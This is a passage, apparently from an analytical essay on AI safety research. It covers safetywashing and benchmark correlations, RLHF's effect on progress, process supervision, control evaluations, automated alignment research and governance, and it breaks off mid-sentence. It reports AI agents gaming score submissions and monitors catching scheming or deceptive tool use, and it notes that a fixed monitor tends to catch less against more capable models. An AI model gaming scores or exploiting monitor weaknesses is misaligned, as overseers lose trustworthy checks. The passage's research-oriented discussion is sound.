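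One score per model, its position on the first principal component, accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results across all 12 benchmarks. These scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for the largest Mixtral.

Spearman correlation compares rankings. If no two models tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here is an invented example with five models and two safety benchmarks, where rank 5 is the most capable or the safest.

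| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank, benchmark 1 | d² | Safety rank, benchmark 2 | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| S | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| T | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | | | 4 | | 36 |

With five models, n(n² − 1) is 120. Benchmark 1 gives 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, so the more capable models are mostly safer. Benchmark 2 gives 1 − 216/120 = −0.8, so the more capable models are mostly less safe.

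Ren and colleagues write these correlations as percentages, so 0.8 becomes 80%, and count anything below 40% as low. For comparison, their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
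| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike regardless of age, race or gender | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Not seeking power in text-based games | −46.1% |
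| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability, so a developer could raise many "safety" scores just by training a larger model. On QuALITY, scores correlated even more closely with training compute (91.6%) than with capability.

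Capability predicts sycophancy about as well as it predicts people's votes on the website Chatbot Arena (62.1%), but in the opposite direction, so the two are not independent. A negative correlation does rule out one kind of safetywashing. If larger models are more sycophantic, nobody can pass off a larger model as progress against sycophancy. The WMDP result is close to automatic, because the benchmark is a knowledge test that gives higher scores for wrong answers, and almost any exam scored that way would produce a similar result.

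### Benchmarks and methods

GPQA and QuALITY matter most here because researchers use them in work on scalable oversight. Ren and colleagues conclude that both are capability benchmarks, which seems right. They also conclude that many oversight methods developed with such datasets tend to be repackaged ways of improving general capability, but that doesn't follow from the correlations.

GPQA and QuALITY are sets of questions on which researchers try out oversight methods. These experiments test what happens when people or other models supervise a model. In the QuALITY experiment by Bowman and colleagues, for example, people's help raised the same model's score by about ten points. The correlation is based on how well 26 unsupervised models answer the questions, so it can't show whether such a gain exists. If a new method raised every model's score by exactly ten points, the ranking would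 stay the same and the correlation would still be 88.8%.

Ren and colleagues accept a version of this point elsewhere in the same paper. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, also rewards accuracy. Across language models answering the same exam questions, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a purer measure of calibration. They call the Brier score highly misleading for comparing models, but say it may work well for comparing calibration techniques on a single model. The same reasoning should apply to comparing oversight methods on a single model.

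They reply that such rules rarely last. Early researchers on image recognition proposed measures of robustness that controlled for general accuracy, but later work gradually stopped using them. Google DeepMind reported results from part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's designers had included that part to check ordinary question-answering. Scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capability. If a benchmark becomes popular, developers will be tempted to raise the score by whatever means is easiest. That incentive is a good reason not to accept a higher GPQA score as evidence of better oversight, but a particular oversight method may still work. The charity would learn more by asking the second team to test one model with and without the new method.

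### Correlation, slope and time

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summarised the paper on the forum LessWrong, where readers raised further objections. A user called nostalgebraist questioned the use of correlation alone. Suppose five models score 70.1, 70.2, 70.3, 70.4 and 70.5 on a safety benchmark, in order of capability. The correlation is perfect, but nobody would advertise a gain of 0.4 points. If the scores were 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, the correlation would be the same and the temptation much greater. For safetywashing, what matters is how much a score rises as capability increases, which is the slope of the line rather than the closeness of the fit.

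adamk, one of the paper's authors, largely agreed. When scores barely vary between models, a targeted safety method will usually stand out even if the correlation with capability is high. He added that this is not always true and that the paper could have explained the point. The 40% line therefore needs a second figure beside it, showing how far scores spread across models.

Another user, shash42, pointed out that more capable models usually come out later, when developers have had more time to work on safety, so the two kinds of score could rise together even if neither caused the other. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models that had received extra safety training. adamk replied that the correlations do not show causation and may not hold for later models or new training techniques. The paper presents them as a starting point for predicting which problems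 will remain as models improve.

In the abstract of the published conference paper, Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to prioritise measures that do not correlate highly with scale. The forum post gives the reason, which is that larger models will tend to solve the other problems anyway. But the post also describes the ideal outcome as finding training techniques that make as many safety properties as possible improve along with capability. If someone found such a technique for sycophancy and every large developer adopted it, the correlation might climb from −66.8% to well above 40%. A later analyst could then mistake the sycophancy benchmark for a test of capability, even though the safety research had completely succeeded. The correlations are therefore more useful for choosing what to work on next than for deciding whether past work counted as safety research.

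A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues say. Random scores would have almost no correlation with capability, but they would be useless. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler fault in a real benchmark, R-Judge, which gives a model records of what AI agents did and asks it to label each one safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.690 on the benchmark's main score, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

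### Newer models

Wang and colleagues also show that a benchmark's correlation with capabilities can depend heavily on which score is used. R-Judge's main score had a correlation of 0.76 with results on the MMLU exam questions, but the rate at which models recognised safe records as safe had a correlation of 0.16. By the 40% rule, R-Judge is a capability test on the first score and a distinct measure of safety on the second.

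They also found, by accident, that correlations across a few models can mislead. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records in R-Judge seemed worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64, but with 18 models it was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The invented example above is even weaker evidence, because shuffling five safety ranks at random gives a correlation of 0.8 or more about once in 15 attempts. Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models, which is better, but many came from the same few families, so they were not really independent.

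Several other studies from 2026 address similar questions with newer models, though none reruns the 2024 analysis benchmark by benchmark. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, such as honesty under pressure and acceptance of correction. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, and a single component explained 60.2% of the variance. Among the 19 models with a score on a general capability index, that component correlated with capability at 0.72. Squaring 0.72 gives about 0.52, so capability accounts for roughly half of the variance in overall alignment.

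That half may not all be due to capability. Models available only from their developers averaged 4.05 out of 5, against 3.41 for models that anyone can download. Petrova and Burden think this probably reflects greater spending on alignment training at the major companies. Those companies also spend more on capability, so shash42's objection about time applies to spending too.

Jagadeesh and colleagues partly avoided the problem because all 13 models they compared came from OpenAI. They took 33 alignment evaluations and statistically removed the part of each score that general capability predicted. If the evaluations had been measuring little except capability, any common pattern should have disappeared. The average correlation between evaluations fell from 0.107 to 0.063, but the first principal component explained 28.8% of the variance after the adjustment, compared with 28.2% before. So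 something other than capability seems to link these evaluations, at least within one company's models. However, the sample of models was small, and the correlations were weak even before the adjustment.

Safety may also not be a single quantity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports how 134 models scored on eight safety benchmarks. One underlying ability explained 47% of the variance in scores and fitted the data badly, while three explained 77% and fitted well. One of the three was strictness in refusing requests. Models that refused more did better on benchmarks of harmful requests and worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises refusing harmless ones. TruthfulQA scores were almost unrelated to strictness. Anyone claiming that a method improves safety more than capability therefore needs to specify which kind of safety they mean.

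Principal component analysis is also open to criticism, because it always produces a first component, whatever the data look like. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts it with latent factor models, in which researchers propose hidden abilities that would explain the scores and then check how well the proposal fits. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* takes that approach, which allowed it to reject the idea of a single ability. The 71% figure from 2024 is a useful summary, but it does not prove that general capability is a single ability.

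For AI agents, whether more capable models are safer still varies by benchmark. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which covers long computer tasks, more capable models generally behaved more safely. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes several benchmarks on which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own.

One of the 2024 conclusions has held up well. Wang et al. and Jagadeesh et al. each compared their safety scores with a measure of general capability that included GPQA.

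### Control evaluations

AI control research is clearly intended to improve safety, but that intention does little to distinguish it from capabilities research, because a safeguard such as the Claude Code mode can also be a selling point.

Control also does well on differential progress, at least in the narrow sense. Adding a monitor to a finished model does not change the model, so the model's own scores on mathematics or programming stay the same. Anomaly detection, the example Hendrycks and Mazeika chose, is probably the most similar earlier research. To demonstrate differential progress, a control team could report how many harmful actions its safeguards stop, how many harmless ones they block by mistake, and how much useful work the agent still completes. Control may indirectly affect capability if a company that trusts its safeguards gives the agent more to do, but a benchmark of the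 model would not detect that effect.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether their training made misbehaviour harder to monitor, which a control researcher would want to know about any new training method. They worried that it might teach a model to hide bad behaviour instead of avoiding it, so they measured how well a monitor could spot misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. They multiplied the share of bad cases that the monitor caught by the share of good cases it correctly passed, so a perfect monitor would score 1 and one that flagged everything would score 0. The monitor did at least as well after the training as before, with its score rising from 0.740 to 0.907 on an evaluation of scheming, from 0.858 to 0.888 on deceptive use of tools, and from 0.513 to 0.561 on cheating at impossible coding tasks.

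The statistical test is harder to apply. Ren and colleagues left out anomaly detection and several other areas because they lacked well-established benchmarks, and none of the benchmarks they included was a control evaluation. Their table has one row per model, whereas a control evaluation gives a result for a combination of an untrusted model, a monitor and a set of permissions. If testers keep the monitor fixed and test it against increasingly capable untrusted models, it will probably catch less, and the correlation with capability will be negative. The Backdoor Code results of Engels and colleagues suggest this. If testers instead keep the untrusted model fixed and use increasingly capable monitors, the correlation will probably be positive.

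Safetywashing is therefore possible in control research too. A developer could replace its monitor with a more capable model, catch more attacks, and present the improvement as a better control technique. To tell whether the technique itself had improved, an outsider would need to see the old and new versions tested with the same monitor against the same untrusted model.

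## Does research on oversight and control speed up AI development?

A safety technique can improve a product without speeding up AI development. If another company would have found the same technique a month later, the field gained a month at most. Whether safety researchers sped up progress therefore depends on what would have happened without their work. Nobody can observe that directly, so both the people who blame them and the people who defend them are partly guessing.

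Some safety work makes models more useful, and some gives developers a better signal to train on. Safeguards may also lead a developer to use a model it would otherwise have held back. AI agents that can do safety research can probably do capabilities research too.

### RLHF and ChatGPT

RLHF began partly as safety research. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 papers on debate and amplification, worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as groundwork for those methods, because they also need a model to learn from expensive human judgements and most machine learning researchers he had spoken to thought this impractical. In late 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any earlier consumer app.

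In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work. He argued that researchers need to build a basic method before they can study how it fails, because few people will listen to warnings about a method that nobody has tried. He also thought the commercial effect was small, because companies could get nearly the same results from imitation (training a model on examples of good answers) and somebody would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He argued that holding it back would have hidden how capable the models already were, and progress would have jumped once people noticed.

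Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is about three days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 that had attracted far less public interest. He estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. He also doubted that someone else would have done the RLHF work otherwise. Between the two releases, the only other capabilities-focused company to build its own RLHF system was Anthropic, whose staff included many of the same people.

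Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and let people talk to the model directly, at a time when few people had noticed how much language models had improved. The closest thing to a test was comparing two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one with only supervised training. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. However, the models' training data may also have differed, and average scores on ordinary tasks are weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves when thousands of users try to provoke it.

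Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot was better evidence. It became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, RLHF might determine whether a company can sell a chatbot. Another commenter blamed sloppy training, because older models without RLHF had not shown all the same faults. Both explanations relied on guesses about what Microsoft had done.

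Habryka and Christiano also tried to translate investment into an effect on AI timelines. Habryka took total AI investment in 2023 to be $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2–5% of it. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Both estimates are for the whole release, and RLHF accounts for only part of its effect.

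A third commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF did little good if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that safety researchers got RLHF working before it was worth much commercially, which gave them a head start on harder methods. But he said the head start was less useful than he had hoped, because debate and similar methods turned out to need models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, because safety researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and done something else in the meantime. This concession weakens his defence more than the dispute over ChatGPT's popularity does, since it applies even if his work sped up AI development only slightly.

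### Better feedback as a better training signal

Researchers can't rerun the launch of ChatGPT without RLHF, but they can compare two kinds of feedback on the same task. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, compared two ways to train reward models, which score another model's work, to judge solutions to competition mathematics problems. Outcome supervision trains the reward model only on whether each final answer was right, while process supervision trains it on people's verdicts on the individual steps, up to the first mistake. The team collected about 800,000 of these verdicts on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

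To test a reward model, Lightman and colleagues had one fixed model write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems. The reward model picked its favourite, and a program checked the final answer. A process-supervised model scores a solution by the probability that every step is correct:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

A ten-step solution with each step rated at 95% scores 0.60. If one step's rating falls to 10%, the score drops to 0.06, so a single bad step is enough to give a long solution a low score.

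The process-supervised model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome-supervised model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. The team also tested the models on recent exams that could not have been in their training data, having them choose among 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | Most common answer | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
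|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

These comparisons were not quite fair because the two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions. The team repeated the experiment with smaller models and identical solutions, which the large process-supervised model labelled instead of humans, and process supervision again did better. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in accuracy between the two methods on primary-school arithmetic problems. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to the earlier study using less feedback.

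An alignment tax is the performance a developer loses by making a model safer. Lightman and colleagues claimed that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it makes a model both safer and more capable, and hoped that this would encourage developers to adopt it. Their experiment measured accuracy, and it clearly supports the claim about capability. They argued that process supervision is also safer, since it rewards reasoning that people have approved instead of any route to the right answer, but they did not test this. They also did not take the next step of using the reward model to train the model that writes the solutions.

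The best-documented reasoning model of early 2025 was trained without process supervision, which weakens the case that this safety work drove the next wave of AI progress. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its model for correct final answers, which it checked with fixed rules, such as running code against tests. During training, the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided both outcome and process reward models for reasoning tasks, because a model in training can learn to exploit a learned reward model's mistakes. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the team had tried process reward models early on and dropped them, partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether it is correct.

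DeepSeek did accept a small alignment tax elsewhere. Its model tended to mix languages in its written reasoning, so the team added a reward for using only one. This slightly reduced performance but made the reasoning easier for people to follow.

Checking only the final answer also has a cost, since it rewards lucky guesses. *PRIME* (2026) describes this as a weakness of most current training with checkable answers. It matters most for mathematical proofs, where there may be no final answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how DeepSeek returned to learned graders for this purpose:

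1. Mathematicians scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a verifier to explain each proof's flaws and predict its score.
2. The verifier could predict the right score while inventing flaws, so the team trained a second model to check whether the flaws were real. The average quality of the verifier's explanations, as the second model rated them, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.
3. The team trained a third model to write proofs, with the verifier's score as its main reward.
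4. As the proofs got harder to judge, the team ran many checks on each one and used the results to train a better verifier. In the last two rounds, these automatic checks replaced human labelling entirely.

Using a lot of computing power, the finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

This system resembles those that scalable oversight researchers have proposed, in which models check work that people are slow to grade and other models check the checkers. Shao and colleagues present it as a way to build more capable mathematical AI. DeepSeek may have drawn on safety research, but a company that wants better proofs has good reason to invent a proof checker on its own.

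OpenAI's work raises the same doubt. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other to produce clearer, more verifiable text* describes a project in which a strong model learned to write solutions that a much weaker model could check, with the aim of making them clearer to people too. Shortly before GPT-5's release, The Decoder reported that OpenAI was increasingly relying on a "universal verifier" that rates a model's outputs during training. The similarity suggests that one project may have led to the other, but doesn't establish it.

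### Control as permission to deploy

Control does not usually change the model, so it can affect the pace of AI development only through how developers use the models they have. For example, the company with the billing database might consider a new coding agent too risky to use, but start using it once control researchers provide safeguards the company trusts. Redwood Research hopes for something similar, with developers using risky models, under control, for work that makes later models safer.

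Whether the safeguards reduce risk depends on what the company would have done without them. In this invented example with two agents, the company uses an agent if the value of its work exceeds the expected loss from accidents and sabotage plus the cost of any safeguards. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Riskier agent | Less risky agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the agent's work | 10 | 10 |
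| Expected loss without safeguards | 15 | 8 |
| Decision without safeguards | Hold back | Use |
| Cost of safeguards | 4 | 4 |
| Expected loss with safeguards | 3 | 3 |
| Decision with safeguards | Use | Use |
| Effect of safeguards on expected loss | Up from 0 to 3 | Down from 8 to 3 |

The same safeguards raise the expected loss in one case and lower it in the other. A company that fears falling behind its competitors will use more of its agents with or without safeguards, so control mostly benefits it. These calculations leave out harm to people outside the company, which its managers may not count.

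The company could also be wrong about how well the safeguards work. Redwood Research expects control tests to understate the risk, so a company that takes the results at face value might use an agent it should have held back.

In *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), Oliver Guest, Michael Aird and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describe four problems that could make support for alignment work counterproductive by increasing large-scale risks from AI. Because alignment work also has commercial value, they advise governments and other public-interest institutions to support specifically the kinds that reduce accidents or misuse. A funder following that advice would ask what developers are likely to do with a safeguard as well as whether it works.

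Safeguards can also slow a developer down. Monitors use computing power, people take time to approve actions, and an agent with fewer permissions can do less. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which teams of Claude agents worked for up to 48 hours on fixing faults in other models. The team had another Claude model read the code for every proposed method before the agents could run it, instead of having a person approve each experiment, and kept some of the test data where the agents could not reach it.

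These safeguards were meant to prevent cheating rather than catastrophe, but they show why automatic monitoring matters commercially. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, two minutes of human checking for every hour of an agent's work would cost $5, more than the agent. With a cheap automatic monitor, a developer can afford to run many more agents.

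Stricter limits can lead to lost work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues considered capping how often their agents could submit results for scoring, because the agents used repeated submissions to game the score. A cap helped only if it was very low, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. The team instead allowed unlimited submissions and disqualified the cheating it detected.

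### Automated safety research

Both Anthropic studies asked whether AI agents can do safety research themselves. Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem in scalable oversight called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model, standing in for people, teaches a stronger one, and the researcher tries to get the best performance out of the stronger model without showing it the correct answers. The team measured success as the "performance gap recovered":

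PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct answers − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% after training on correct answers, a student that scores 75% after training on the teacher's answers has a PGR of 0.75.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Their best method also worked on new types of task, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The paper describes the problem as unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system,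 the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

The study by Chen and colleagues covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train each fault out of a small open model. For each safety benchmark, the team calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the agents had closed. They then combined the results so that a method had to improve every benchmark to score well. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. Models trained with their methods also outscored the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

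Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each devising methods. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal on deception at only 20%. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the 28 researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

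In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training. This result is more impressive than those on small models because developers would eventually need weaker systems to help align stronger ones.

The gains may have come with an alignment tax (a loss of capability). Scores on a test of instruction-following fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, although Anthropic's summary says that the agents fixed all ten faults without degrading capabilities. The methods passed the team's check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. If the training had no effect on instruction-following, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times.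 The true probability is higher because the runs shared the same questions and some started from the same model, but some loss still seems likely.

Both studies chose problems with clear scores. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that the most important parts of alignment research lack such scores. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, is a co-author. The paper focuses on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a test of honesty reveals about how a much more capable model would behave in use.

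Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents could get such tasks badly wrong even if they are not working against anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

Shared mistakes are especially dangerous when someone combines many results into one judgement of safety. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false and would make them all wrong if it were, that chance is at least 10%. Later experiments would eventually expose such an error in most sciences, but in alignment a developer might discover it only after deploying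 a dangerous model.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the study by Chen and colleagues, cites this argument and acknowledges that its results may not extend to open-ended research. Bowkis and colleagues expected agents to do well on tasks with clear scores, so the tests by Wen and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues don't refute their argument.

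Capabilities research has more tasks of that kind. A team can train a model, test it on a benchmark, change something and try again. If agents speed up whatever people can measure, they will probably help capabilities more than alignment, and Chen and colleagues share this worry. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He points out that much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people are fairly good at judging. If AI work is hard to check, that would also slow the automation of capabilities research, so companies have a strong incentive to solve the problem. But he thinks safety researchers may run out of time unless developers hold back on capabilities.

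Oversight research and capabilities research require mostly the same skills. The agents in both studies read earlier work, wrote training code, ran experiments and learned from the results. A capabilities team could give them a different benchmark to improve. Anthropic has published the software that runs the agents in the later study, and some of what the two teams learned would apply to any automated research. For example, agents made more progress when each started from a different idea, and they seemed to do worse when they could not read one another's findings.

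Even so, capabilities research has probably influenced safety research more than the reverse so far. Both teams used general-purpose Claude models that Anthropic had already built. OpenAI and Anthropic are also automating their own research, and neither needed safety researchers to tell it that agents would be useful for this. In July 2026, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that a researcher at OpenAI rated the company's GPT-5.6 above most human interns at AI research. METR has since attributed most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI help with research.

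Scalable oversight could speed up AI development if it succeeds, because capabilities teams would have more reason to adopt its methods as they improved. A reliable way to train agents on tasks that are hard to supervise would help with alignment, but it would also help any company that wants an AI system to choose research projects or plan a business.

### Evidence and argument

The evidence is strongest for training signals. Lightman and colleagues showed in a direct comparison that more detailed feedback improves results in mathematics, and DeepSeek has since used learned graders to train a better prover. It is much less certain that safety researchers made any of this happen sooner, since developers had their own reasons to want better graders.

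RLHF clearly helped to make a popular product, but every estimate of how much time it saved is a guess. The idea that control lets developers deploy models they otherwise wouldn't is plausible but rests mainly on argument. Developers could help test it by recording, before they add a safeguard, what they would do with the model without one. There is good evidence that agents can improve safety scores, but the claim that automated safety research will speed up capabilities rests only on argument. Commercial demand for research agents also makes any additional effect from safety teams hard to detect.

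## Where does technical safety research end and AI governance begin?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) limits its scope to technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", which leaves out capabilities research. It also excludes research on AI policy, and therefore much of governance. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of frontier developers and government institutes.

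The Consensus groups safety research into four areas:

- Risk assessment is the study of how severe and how likely a harm is, for example by testing models or forecasting their effects.
- Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it and checking that it works as specified.
- Control is monitoring and intervention, the engineers' sense of the word.
- Societal resilience is preparation for the failures and misuse that get past everything else.

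AI control and scalable oversight come under Control, while sandboxing, the usual tool of containment, comes mostly under Development. For the agent that works on the billing database, testers would find out whether it could hide a back door in the code (Risk Assessment). Engineers would train it not to do this and limit which files it can change (Development), and a monitor would read each change before it goes live (Control). If a bad change got through and customers lost money, someone would have to notice, warn other companies that use the same agent and restore the accounts (Societal Resilience).

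The 2025 edition treated societal resilience as part of monitoring and control, according to *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Bengio and colleagues made it a separate area in 2026 because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Models that anyone can download are the clearest example. Users can remove the safeguards fairly easily, and the developer cannot recall a model after releasing it, so other people have to deal with the results.

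The new area is harder to separate from policy. It includes shared reporting of incidents, ways to identify AI agents online, and the design of institutions for an economy in which agents trade with one another. Many political scientists would call that last topic governance. Even risk assessment extends to whether a company's managers escalate a worrying test result or play it down.

Bengio and colleagues also accept that technical solutions will be far from enough. Researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to prevent them, but market incentives had not led companies to do so. More technical research would not have helped much in those cases.

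### Governance as a field of research

The political scientist Allan Dafoe described the field in *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He wanted to know which global norms, policies and institutions would best ensure that people develop and use advanced AI beneficially. The agenda has three parts. The first, on the technical landscape, covers what AI can do and may soon be able to do. The second, on AI politics, covers how companies, governments, researchers and the public deal with one another. The third, on ideal governance, covers the arrangements they should aim for.

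Dafoe's slides for a later talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list AI safety under the technical landscape, alongside forecasting and measuring progress. On this view, governance researchers need to understand safety research, among other things. According to the 2018 agenda, views vary widely on how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. If a cheap monitor is enough, a government can simply require one. If safety takes years of extra work, rival companies and countries may have to agree to wait for it. A safety researcher can help estimate the delay but has no special expertise in getting rivals to accept it. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk at Stanford, Dafoe said that work on governance must draw on the full range of social science and policy expertise.

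Technical AI governance lies between the two fields. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines it as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Such work can show policymakers where they need to act, for example by tracking how convincing AI-generated video has become. It can also help them compare possible rules, and it can make a rule enforceable. For instance, policymakers in several countries have taken up the idea of watermarking AI-generated content, although it is unclear whether current watermarks work well enough for their purposes.

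Reuel and colleagues say that technical AI governance differs from safety research in purpose, because it does not aim to make AI systems safer directly. But many of the same techniques appear in both their catalogue and the Singapore Consensus.

| Technique | Where the Singapore Consensus puts it | Where Reuel and colleagues put it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of what a model can do | Risk assessment | Assessment |
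| Secure access for outside evaluators | Risk assessment | Access |
| Chips that can prove what computation they ran | Control | Verification and security |
| Ways to recognise AI-generated content | Societal resilience | Verification |
| Tracking how AI spreads and what it affects | Societal resilience | Ecosystem monitoring |

The difference in purpose matters for the record of the billing agent's actions, which both the company's staff and a regulator might use. The regulator also needs to know that the company has not edited the record or left out unfavorable parts. Proving this to an outsider, ideally without revealing the company's code or its customers' details, is a problem in technical AI governance, and it would exist even if the agent were perfectly aligned.

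Reuel and colleagues do not think that solving every problem in their catalogue would solve AI governance. Some of the goals conflict. For example, giving many researchers access to a model can make it harder to secure. Some tools can also be abused. Hardware that monitors the largest training runs could let a government spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes. Engineers can make such a tool more private or more accurate, but whether a government should have it is a political decision.

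### From a test result to a legal duty

In practice, most findings about dangerous capabilities reach the law through two kinds of document, safety cases and frontier safety frameworks.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has to cover the system's whole life cycle and how its safeguards interact with each other and with the outside world, as well as test results.

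Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes how an argument that AI systems will not sabotage their developer might change over time. At first, the argument can rely mainly on the systems being incapable of serious sabotage. As that becomes harder to show, developers will probably need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive people. These correspond to containment, control and alignment. Later still, AI systems may have done much of the research behind the argument. The policy warns that the evidence would then be suspect because the systems might have manipulated it.

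A frontier safety framework determines when a developer has to make such an argument. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and by March 2026 11 other companies had adopted something similar, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A finding about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 shows how the documents fit together:

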